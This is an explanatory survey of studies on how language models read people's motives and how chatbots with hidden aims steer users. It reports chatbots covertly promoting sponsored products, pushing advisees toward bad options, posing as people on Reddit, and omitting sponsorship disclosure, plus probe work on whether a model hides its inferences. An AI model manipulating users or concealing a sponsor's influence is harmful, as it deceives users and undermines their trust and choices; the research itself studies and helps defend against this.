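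In the story, a doctor named Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, he either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Raters then rate their agreement with 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. Three statements concern duty ("do the right thing"), three concern for others ("help others"), three self-interest ("gain an advantage") and three intent to harm ("make others look bad").

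The human ratings came from two samples, of 125 and 742 people. Each of the five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered as 200 imaginary participants per version, with ages, genders and student status similar to those of the real participants. The table compares the larger human sample with the average of the five models.

| Motive | People, if he told compliance | Models, if he told compliance | People, if he told a newspaper | Models, if he told a newspaper |
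|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 5.09 | 5.82 | 3.49 | 5.63 |
| Concern for others | 3.42 | 5.05 | 2.66 | 4.66 |
| Self-interest | 2.56 | 1.79 | 3.68 | 2.10 |
| Intent to harm | 2.13 | 1.26 | 3.74 | 1.78 |

People rated a doctor who went to a newspaper slightly higher on intent to harm than on sense of duty. The models rated him almost as dutiful as a doctor who went to compliance instead. Going to the newspaper rather than compliance raised people's ratings of intent to harm by 1.6 points and the models' by 0.5.

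Models and people also disagreed about whether reporting fraud shows concern for others. In the smaller human sample, people rated Dr Bauer no higher on this measure when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet. Every model rated him higher when he reported it, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

The researchers could easily have missed these differences if they had asked only about Dr Bauer's moral character, because the models' average character ratings across the four versions correlated with people's at .75 or more. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four averages. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's ratings correlated with people's at .92 even though it rated silence and going to the press almost identically.

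People who suspected Dr Bauer of wanting to harm his colleague thought less of his character. This link was weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher are cautious about this result because the models' ratings left little variation to analyse. Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of answers gave the highest rating, 6, to all three statements about duty.

### Newer models and free answers

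The five models were fairly old by the time of the study, but newer ones give similar ratings. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, along with Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four Claude models rated his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower, and his intent to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. Their ratings of his sense of duty were close to people's, except when he went to the newspaper, where they were higher.

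When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others, so the models don't rate everyone favorably.

Rating scales present raters with motives they might not have thought of. Wu and Shi therefore also used an earlier study in which 201 people explained in their own words why an insurance employee, Stephan, had acted as he did after learning that colleagues had misled customers. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the story's four versions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted all the answers by motive without being told which came from people.

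People named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on the version. Gemma did so in 0% to 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence about Stephan moving his armchair, the share was 0% to 7%, so the increase came mainly from the grudge rather than the extra text. In terms of Levine's truth-default theory, the grudge triggered suspicion.

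The gap between Gemma and people is hard to interpret. The 201 people differed from each other, and the more cynical ones may have supplied most of the hostile answers, whereas a model that gives its best guess each time could almost never mention harm, even if it assigned harm a 10% chance. Wu and Shi also kept only Gemma's first sentence, which leaves less room for a second motive. But neither point explains the lower ratings of intent to harm, which the models had to give separately.

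Gemma's free answers about the other motives were unstable. The armchair sentence, which should have made no difference, raised the share of answers mentioning duty from 35% to 72% when Stephan told compliance and lowered it from 35% to 9% when he told the regulator. The results for intent to harm are much steadier, so those are the ones worth relying on.

### Does the model keep its suspicions to itself?

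A model might attribute little malice to Dr Bauer because it doesn't infer any. It might also infer some but leave it out of the answer, perhaps because its training discouraged it from accusing people who report fraud. A better question might get the model to report malice it has inferred, but won't help if it hasn't inferred any.

Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these explanations in Gemma with linear probes, the same kind of simple formula that Heidari and colleagues used to separate tests from real chats. They wrote descriptions of 70 everyday events, each with four possible motives. In one, Tom tells the landlord that his upstairs neighbour keeps a dog. He does it because the lease forbids pets, because the dog is alone all day, because he wants the neighbour's larger flat, or because he wants to get the neighbour into trouble after an argument about noise. For each motive, Wu and Shi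 trained a probe to recognise the texts that stated it.

They then gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer with one statement to rate, and took two measurements just before it answered. For the internal reading, they applied the probe for that motive to the numbers Gemma had computed. For the stated rating, they averaged the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability Gemma gave each. For example, if Gemma gave 2 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, the rating would be 2.4.

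To compare the two, Wu and Shi put both on the same scale:

score = (reading − average for texts with the opposite motive) / (average for texts with the motive − average for texts with the opposite motive)

One scale runs from intent to harm to duty, and another from self-interest to concern for others. A score of 1 for duty means that Dr Bauer resembles the characters in the everyday texts who act out of duty, and a score of 0 means that he resembles those who want to harm someone.

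| Motive | Internal reading, told compliance | Stated rating, told compliance | Internal reading, told authorities | Stated rating, told authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, Gemma's stated ratings and internal readings were both near zero and didn't differ reliably, so Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma isn't hiding suspicions. For duty and concern for others, the stated ratings were well above the internal readings, so they conclude that Gemma reports more virtue than it infers.

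### How far to trust the probes

A low internal reading is informative only if the probe would have detected the motive had it been present. The probe for intent to harm passed this test, as its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story explicitly described Dr Bauer's wish to harm Dr Schmitt. When the story only gave him a reason for resentment, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the stated rating by 0.20.

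The probe for self-interest did less well. When the story made the two doctors rivals for a job, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's internal reading rose by only 0.03. Gemma evidently used the rivalry in its rating, but the probe mostly failed to detect it. The low internal reading for self-interest may therefore reflect the probe's limits more than Gemma's judgment. This is a problem for research on concealed aims, where the hidden motive is usually personal gain.

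The result for intent to harm is also slightly in doubt. Gemma's internal readings were slightly higher than its stated ratings, as they would be if it were holding something back. The differences were 0.12 and 0.15, and the ranges that Wu and Shi calculated for them include zero. However, both differences lie at the very edge of their ranges, and an estimate normally falls well inside its range, so the ranges may not describe the uncertainty well.

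The evidence that Gemma exaggerates duty is weaker than it looks in the table. Reporting medical fraud is a more obvious duty than reporting a dog, so Dr Bauer may deserve a score above 1. When the story stated that he acted out of professional duty, Gemma's rating rose to between 1.41 and 1.44, while the internal reading reached only 0.84 to 0.92. When he told compliance, the internal reading was 75% to 82% of its level in that version and the stated rating was 82% to 84% of its own, so most of the gap disappears. When he told the authorities, a gap of at least nine percentage points remains.

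For concern for others, the same check leaves a large gap between the internal reading and the stated rating. When Dr Bauer told compliance, the internal reading was less than a tenth of its level in the version that stated his concern for patients, while the stated rating was more than half of its level in that version. So there is stronger evidence that Gemma's ratings overstate his wish to help people than that they overstate his sense of duty.

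Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal numbers by adding part of the difference between their averages for texts with a motive and for texts with its opposite. Adding 88% of the difference for intent to harm raised Gemma's average rating of that motive to the human level and brought its rating of self-interest close. But Gemma's rating of concern for others, which was already too high, rose further. The change seems to have made Dr Bauer look worse in general, without making Gemma's view of him more like people's. The rating of duty barely moved until the shift reached about 80%, and then dropped steeply.

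These measurements come from one small model. The Claude models' ratings show the same pattern, but Wu and Shi couldn't examine those models' internal numbers, so the cause may be different.

### Too cynical or too charitable?

There is no ground truth for judging whether people's ratings or the models' are more accurate, because Dr Bauer is fictional and the story gives him no motive. If one whistleblower in 20 acted out of spite, people's 8.5% to 16.3% would be too high and Gemma's 0% to 1% too low. People can be too suspicious, as the shoppers who distrusted compliments after they had paid may have been.

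In signal detection terms, the models seem to have a higher threshold for suspecting bad motives, but we can't infer their sensitivity from that. Gemma responds strongly to the grudge sentence, which is an obvious clue, but the human participants never saw it, so we don't know whether they would have responded more or less strongly. A grudge also doesn't prove a bad motive, because someone who dislikes a colleague can still report fraud out of duty.

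Researchers could measure sensitivity by paying some participants to report a rule-breaker, letting others report without pay, and then asking people and models to identify which reports were paid.

Dr Bauer also never makes a moral appeal. He doesn't tell the rater why he acted, and he wants nothing from the rater. Listeners can become suspicious when a speaker describes her own virtue. People judge donors more harshly when the donors publicise their own giving than when someone else describes it. Models might likewise be more wary of someone who claims good motives while asking for something. It would take separate tests to learn whether models discount advice from a speaker with a financial incentive, or whether they judge too many statements honest.

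If the charitable pattern carries over to direct requests, a manipulative user could exploit it. Suppose a man with a grudge against a colleague wants a chatbot's help to get him fired, and says he is exposing fraud to protect patients. A model that behaved like Gemma would probably attribute the request to duty and concern for others unless given a reason not to. Its reading would become suspicious if he mentioned the grudge, but he can leave that out.

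## Do users notice when a chatbot has a hidden aim?

Whoever runs a chatbot can give it a hidden aim through its instructions, without telling users. A bookshop could instruct its chatbot to push the books that publishers pay to promote, and a campaign group could instruct one to argue for a policy whenever the subject comes up. Researchers imitate this by writing hidden instructions themselves, then measuring whether users notice anything and whether their choices or opinions change.

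### Advertisements inside the answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that put advertisements in its answers. The system inferred each user's interests and personality from the chat, picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic, and had the model mention it. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements, or with advertisements disclosed in the corner of the screen.

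Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. People generally noticed the product mentions but didn't necessarily see them as advertising. They rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements, whereas those shown the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Very few people clicked on the disclosure. Several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, which only helps if it answers honestly.

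Tang and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot, but *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) measured what they chose. Its shopping bot secretly steered people towards one product, and 36% of participants changed their choice. When the researchers asked, about 61% correctly guessed that the bot was steering them. A generous scoring rule raised that figure by counting as correct half of the people who got the first of two questions wrong. The steering also worked on people who guessed correctly, but some of them may have realised what the bot was doing only when asked, after they had chosen.

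### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic shop. The researchers recruited 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each picked a Kindle book to receive after the study. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so random choices would land on a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

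The researchers tested four versions of the chatbot. One listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and another had instructions to persuade users to choose them. A third had the same instructions, but the researchers warned users about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions to persuade users so subtly that they wouldn't notice.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

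| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Almost no one noticed the promotion on the search page, but it also had almost no effect, so a low detection score doesn't mean that a system is influencing people. Subtlety roughly halved the persuading chatbot's detection score, but it also halved the chatbot's influence, from 41 percentage points above chance to 21, presumably because a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't praise a book as enthusiastically. The warning and labels doubled the detection score but reduced sponsored choices by only 6 points, a difference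 that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the low scores came from people who noticed no bias. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot and 15% of those who talked to the subtle one reported any. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured, with average accuracies of 80% and 68% respectively.

However, the question may have missed some people who noticed. Participants who had received a warning and seen the labels still averaged only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they may not have connected sponsorship with bias. Someone who recognised a labelled book as an advertisement and thought that was fair could truthfully say that the chatbot wasn't biased. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every version of the shop promoted sponsored books.

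After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. About a third kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so most of those who had wanted their book still did. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were probably no worse on average than the others.

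### Advisers that recommend a worse option

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that was bad for the user. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these included choosing a fitness tracker and handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription.

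Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser tried to help, another had a hidden objective to promote a bad option, and a third had a hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics.

| Outcome | Helpful adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a bad option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a bad option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
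| Called the adviser helpful, money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, money | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% rather than 28.3% for the helpful adviser on money. That would make the effect smaller, but still large.)

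Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants about ulterior motives, so the last two rows count only people who mentioned them unprompted. The true hit rates were probably higher, but the suspicions people reported were not prompted by a question. Almost no one suspected the helpful adviser of ulterior motives, so the false-alarm rate was close to zero.

They also infer from the helpfulness ratings that most participants were unaware of the manipulation. But some may have noticed the motive and liked the advice anyway, as the Lenovo fans did with the salesperson. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a conversation. It instead asks participants what they think the assistant was trying to achieve, and then reveals the assistant's hidden incentive.

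The psychological tactics didn't lead more people to switch to a bad option, but when the decision was about money, more people mentioned an ulterior motive (29% versus 13%). With only about 39 people in each group, that is a difference of roughly six people. Still, truth-default theory would predict this difference if obvious tactics trigger suspicion.

An adviser can also steer people with sound arguments. Obozrevatel's Russian-language news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code tool to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme. The analysts made four decisions about method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the AI agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had to argue persuasively without distorting the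 data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on average, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. Analysts who already had a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. This is evidence that people can underestimate an adviser's influence. It is weaker evidence that they missed its aim, since an analyst could notice that the agent favoured one option, find its argument convincing, and reasonably regard the conclusion as her own.

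Anthropic deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual, so agents may influence people less in everyday use. The influence on the final decision was also smaller. Support for expanding the programme was 54% when the agent recommended it and 36% when the agent advised against it.

### Writing assistants and warnings

People who write with an AI assistant may not think of it as a speaker, because its suggestions become part of their own text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant influenced the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and their answers to a later survey about social media.

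A later study in *Science Advances* tested whether warnings help. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with assistants that leaned left on some issues and right on others. Their views moved towards the assistant's, and more so than when they read similar suggestions as static text. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference, so detecting the slant might not have protected them.

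Warnings have worked better in conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive in a study of 1,500 participants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that it helped to warn people before they talked to a chatbot that would try to persuade them. One group in its second study also learned the chatbot's specific motives.

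One possible explanation is that people can dispute a chatbot's arguments, while a writing assistant supplies half a sentence and the user finishes it. The warnings also differ. "This assistant may be biased" gives people less information about what to watch for than "this chatbot wants you to oppose the policy". But the evidence is mixed even for conversations. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people who recognised a chatbot's bias were no less susceptible to it, though people who already knew more about AI were modestly less susceptible.

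Like the warning in the stock-tip experiment, a warning about chatbots may just make people distrust all of them. The light-touch literacy studies can't rule this out, because every participant used a chatbot meant to persuade them.

### Eight weeks of hidden political arguments

In nearly all of these experiments, the system was bound to bring up its subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people use a chatbot as they liked for eight weeks. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation with one that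 openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, someone in the middle would move past about 1% of people after the stealth persuasion and about 14% after the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

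"Stealth" describes how the chatbot was meant to behave, and the attitude figures don't show how many people noticed its aim. Even if nobody did, the hidden arguments changed attitudes only about a tenth as much as one open argument. Concealment removes only one obstacle to persuasion, the resistance listeners may feel when they know what a speaker wants. They still have to encounter the argument, pay attention to it and find it convincing.

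The hidden arguments in Kalla's experiment may have had a small average effect because few people regularly chat about economic policy, so few users encountered them. If only one user in ten had ever raised the topic, and each of them had moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average shift would be the observed 0.034. The hidden arguments would then have worked about as well as the open ones on the few people who encountered them. It could also be that everyone encountered the arguments and hardly anyone found them convincing. The first explanation would be more worrying for people who often discuss politics with chatbots.

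Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon describes a UK study of more than 42,000 people in which talking to a language model moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, but he similarly argues that the hard part outside an experiment is getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such effects outside experiments. Successful covert persuasion might not leave visible evidence, so Kalla's direct measurement of attitudes is more informative than the lack of known cases.

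These arguments are much less reassuring about shopping. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book recommendation has already raised the subject the sponsor cares about, so a hidden sales instruction can take effect in every such conversation.

A much smaller study suggests that hidden persuasion can have lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a neutral one. Their judgements moved by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations after the persuading conversations and didn't change after the neutral ones. Participants didn't notice the persuasive intent and found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. Two weeks later, the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations. The sample was small and the effects of persuasion more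 often fade, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on the size of these shifts.

### AI accounts on Reddit

The best-known field case comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any commenter who changes their mind. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted about 1,700 AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary people. One account claimed to belong to a rape survivor and another to a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

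The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that users never raised concerns that AI might have written them. The researchers later decided not to publish the paper.

Some readers may have been suspicious despite the silence, but any suspicion didn't become public enough to stop the experiment. The forum's rules prohibit members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, and a reader who doubts a stranger's story can scroll past. Nobody gave the readers a suspicion probe, and even that could have missed many suspicions.

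The case also provides little evidence about whether people detect persuasive aims, because everyone who comments on r/changemyview is openly trying to change someone's mind. The accounts hid who was writing and that the comments were for research. A reader could fully believe the rape survivor's story and still know that the comment was meant to change someone's mind.

The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, broken the forum's rule on disclosing AI, and used invented traumas to influence them. The system had also tailored some comments to personal details, such as age and politics, that it inferred from users' posting histories. The researchers replied that a university ethics committee had approved the project, that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that people needed to know what malicious users could do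 with the same tools. They also argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic.

Realism is an advantage, but it does little to justify the deception here, since the researchers couldn't measure what readers noticed. Sabour and colleagues also deceived their participants, but those participants had agreed to take part in a study. Sabour's team also screened out people at risk of distress, used imaginary decisions and explained everything afterwards.

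### Do models disclose a sponsor?

Users wouldn't need to detect a sponsor's influence if the chatbot disclosed it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose this influence when they help users book flights. Hidden instructions encouraged but didn't strictly require the model to prioritise airlines that paid its company a commission. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

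Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. But a model that recommends sponsors less often isn't necessarily more open about them. In the disclosure test, Claude 4.5 Opus left out the sponsorship 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 89% of the time.

The models rarely gave false information about the flights. Some described the sponsored option more favorably or left out prices that would make it look bad, so checking their factual claims wouldn't have revealed the commission. The rates come from 2025 models doing one kind of task. A company could also instruct its model to disclose sponsorship, and Wu and colleagues point out that failing to disclose it could break US rules against deceptive advertising.

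## Language models as listeners

Someone who asks a chatbot to find a hotel relies on it to read hotels' descriptions of themselves and allow for their interest in getting bookings. In the whistleblower studies, models mostly gave charitable explanations of a third person's behaviour. Other tests make the model the listener and measure how readily it accepts claims from a speaker who has something to gain.

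In 2025, Wu and colleagues ran three experiments on motivational vigilance, which means adjusting how much you believe a speaker based on the speaker's intentions and incentives. They compared language models with Oktar and colleagues' equations.

### Advice, spied answers and bonuses

The first experiment compared advice with an answer that the listener secretly saw. An adviser may want to mislead you, but someone who doesn't know you are looking at their answer has no reason to. Two players each worked out the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. One had easy pictures, and the other had hard pictures with the same answers. After guessing once, the second player saw a number from the first player, labelled as either advice or a spied answer, and could then guess again.

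GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both parts. Both models moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, and moved further when the game rewarded cooperation than when the players were rivals. People in an earlier version also trusted spied answers slightly more, moving 37% of the way towards a spied answer and 34% of the way towards advice.

When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they moved further, by more than 60% in three of four cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can increase a model's trust in what others say. But the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people, so relying more on the other player may have been sensible.

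The second experiment repeated Oktar and colleagues' first experiment with ten language models. Each model judged a recommendation for all 16 combinations of informant and bonus. In some prompts the model had received the recommendation, and in others it was advising a user who had received it. Wu and colleagues put each model's own ratings of the informants and bonuses into the equations, then compared the predictions with the model's judgements. The table omits three small models, which scored between .29 and .61 on the first measure.

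| Model | Correlation with the equations' predictions | Correlation with people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .91 | .94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .88 | .92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .85 | .94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .79 | .93 |
| o3-mini | .72 | .71 |
| o1 | .71 | .86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .33 | .64 |

The three lowest-scoring models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's average combines a correlation of .79 when it had received the recommendation itself with one of −.14 when it was helping a user, which is the more common role for a chatbot. Wu and colleagues ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 or more for the others, so noise may explain part of their lower scores, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between DeepSeek-R1's two roles.

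GPT-4o's score of .91 is less impressive than it looks. In the human experiment, subtracting the incentive from the informant's benevolence worked about as well as the equations, so a language model that had only learned to trust friends and distrust commissions could also score highly. The researchers also told GPT-4o about every bonus, as they had told the human participants.

### Sponsored videos

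For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took transcripts of the sponsored segments in 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos. They removed the brand names so that a model couldn't rely on information about the product from its training data. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated the product's quality, the channel's gain from the deal and the channel's trustworthiness, each in a separate conversation.

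The close fit almost disappeared. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations with the equations averaged .06 and ranged from −.01 to .19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the average to .18, with a high of .31 for GPT-4o.

These correlations measure whether a model's rating of a product follows from its own ratings of the channel's gain and trustworthiness, so they don't show that the models believed the advertisements. In the credit-card story, only the informant and the bonus changed, so little else could affect the answer, but in the transcripts the product changed as well. A model that rated a well-described coat above a dubious supplement could get a low correlation even if it was suitably sceptical of both channels.

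Wu and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate the transcripts, so people's ratings might fit the equations just as badly. YouTube sponsorships are openly commercial, so the experiment can't show whether a model would notice a speaker's hidden motive.

The equations fitted the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because long transcripts distract the models. But six of the 24 correlations in that comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real ratings almost never produce this, so in each of those cases one set of numbers probably didn't vary at all.

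### A puzzle game with a misleading adviser

The models in these experiments came out in 2024 and early 2025. In February 2026, Robinson and colleagues published tests of five models, four of which, including GPT-5, came out later in 2025. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores may not apply to current ones either.

One model played Sokoban while another advised it. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The researchers gave the adviser the correct solution and told it either to help the player or to make it fail. Players normally knew only that the advice might or might not be useful. In a third version, the researchers warned them that the adviser might be trying to mislead them.

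Robinson and colleagues scored each player's vigilance as

vigilance = (advice handled well − advice handled badly) / trials in which advice could have mattered

A player handles advice well if it solves a puzzle despite a misleading adviser, or if it solves a puzzle with a helpful adviser's advice that it couldn't solve alone. The score runs from −1 to 1. In the table, "success at misleading" is how often the model, as adviser, made others fail puzzles they could solve alone.

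| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Success at misleading | Vigilance | Vigilance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | .73 | .76 | .96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | .55 | −.42 | −.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | .61 | .03 | .63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | .59 | .16 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | .43 | −.07 | −.06 |

Grok 4 Fast could solve nearly every puzzle alone, but judging by its score, it solved only about a quarter of them with a misleading adviser. Robinson and colleagues found no reliable link between how well models solved the puzzles and how persuasive or vigilant they were, although five models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

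GPT-5's high vigilance score shows that it resisted bad advice, but not that it could tell good advisers from bad ones. It solved every puzzle alone, so a helpful adviser couldn't improve its results, and only the misleading advisers counted towards its score. A player that ignored everyone would have scored a perfect 1. Ignoring all advice would hurt weaker players, though. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 28% of puzzles alone, while players with helpful advisers solved 88% on average.

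The warning had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost none on DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Sonnet 4. However, the researchers gave it only to players with misleading advisers, so they did not test whether Gemini would also have rejected good advice after a warning. As in the stock-tip experiment, the warning may have made Gemini distrust all advice.

Players also wrote more reasoning when they resisted misleading advice than when they played alone. They generally wrote less when they failed a puzzle they could have solved alone, as if they had followed the advice instead of checking it.

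### Trusting a teacher

A listener can also wrongly distrust someone who is trying to help. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, propose testing this with language tutors, some of whom care most about immediate results and others about long-term understanding. They report that prompting models to reason about a tutor's aims raised the correlation between the models' judgements and people's to .958.

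These results can't be used as evidence. For ten models, the paper gives 30 correlations on the tutoring task, and all 30 match Wu and colleagues' results for credit cards, houses and prescriptions to three decimal places. Another 16 correlations, supposedly from real language lessons, also match the YouTube results. Different tasks wouldn't produce 46 identical correlations, so these comparison figures can't be independent measurements of how models respond to teachers, and the claimed improvement over them has no sound basis.

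### Conversations that people have labelled

Many computer scientists test detection more directly by showing a model a conversation and asking whether it contains manipulation. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early and widely used collection of conversations, defines mental manipulation as using language to change or control what someone feels or perceives, for the speaker's benefit.

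The 4,000 dialogues come from film scripts. Manipulation is fairly rare in films, so the researchers searched for likely examples in two ways. They looked for 175 phrases such as "nobody cares about me", and they trained a classifier on dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged and they had then checked. Of the 1,378 flagged dialogues they checked, they judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative.

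Seventeen students then labelled the dialogues, with three students reading each one. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was .596:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 0 means that people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Wang and colleagues call the score of .596 moderate, and expected no better on such a subjective question. All three students agreed on 2,915 of the dialogues. Later researchers often use only those dialogues, which leaves out the ones that people found hardest.

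About 69% of the 2,915 dialogues are manipulative, so a program that always answers "manipulative" gets 69% right. Many published scores look poor by comparison. Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* that Llama 3.1 8B was 69.5% accurate without examples or extra training. It flagged 99% of the manipulative dialogues but must have flagged nearly all the others too. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B flagged only 4% of the manipulative ones.

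Training on the dataset helped. Abdidizaji and colleagues' best version was 82.6% accurate and caught 89% of the manipulative dialogues, though the reported rates imply that it also flagged about 30% of the others. Naming the technique was much harder, and the best accuracy was 36%.

### Asking what each speaker wants

Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, tried to make GPT-4 think about motives first. They had it summarise what each speaker wanted, then gave it the summaries along with the dialogue and asked whether there was manipulation. The table compares this with asking directly. (Some of the counts follow from the published rates.)

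| Method | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Other dialogues cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 418 | 187 | 96 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Intent summaries first | 475 | 130 | 110 | 161 | 72.6% |
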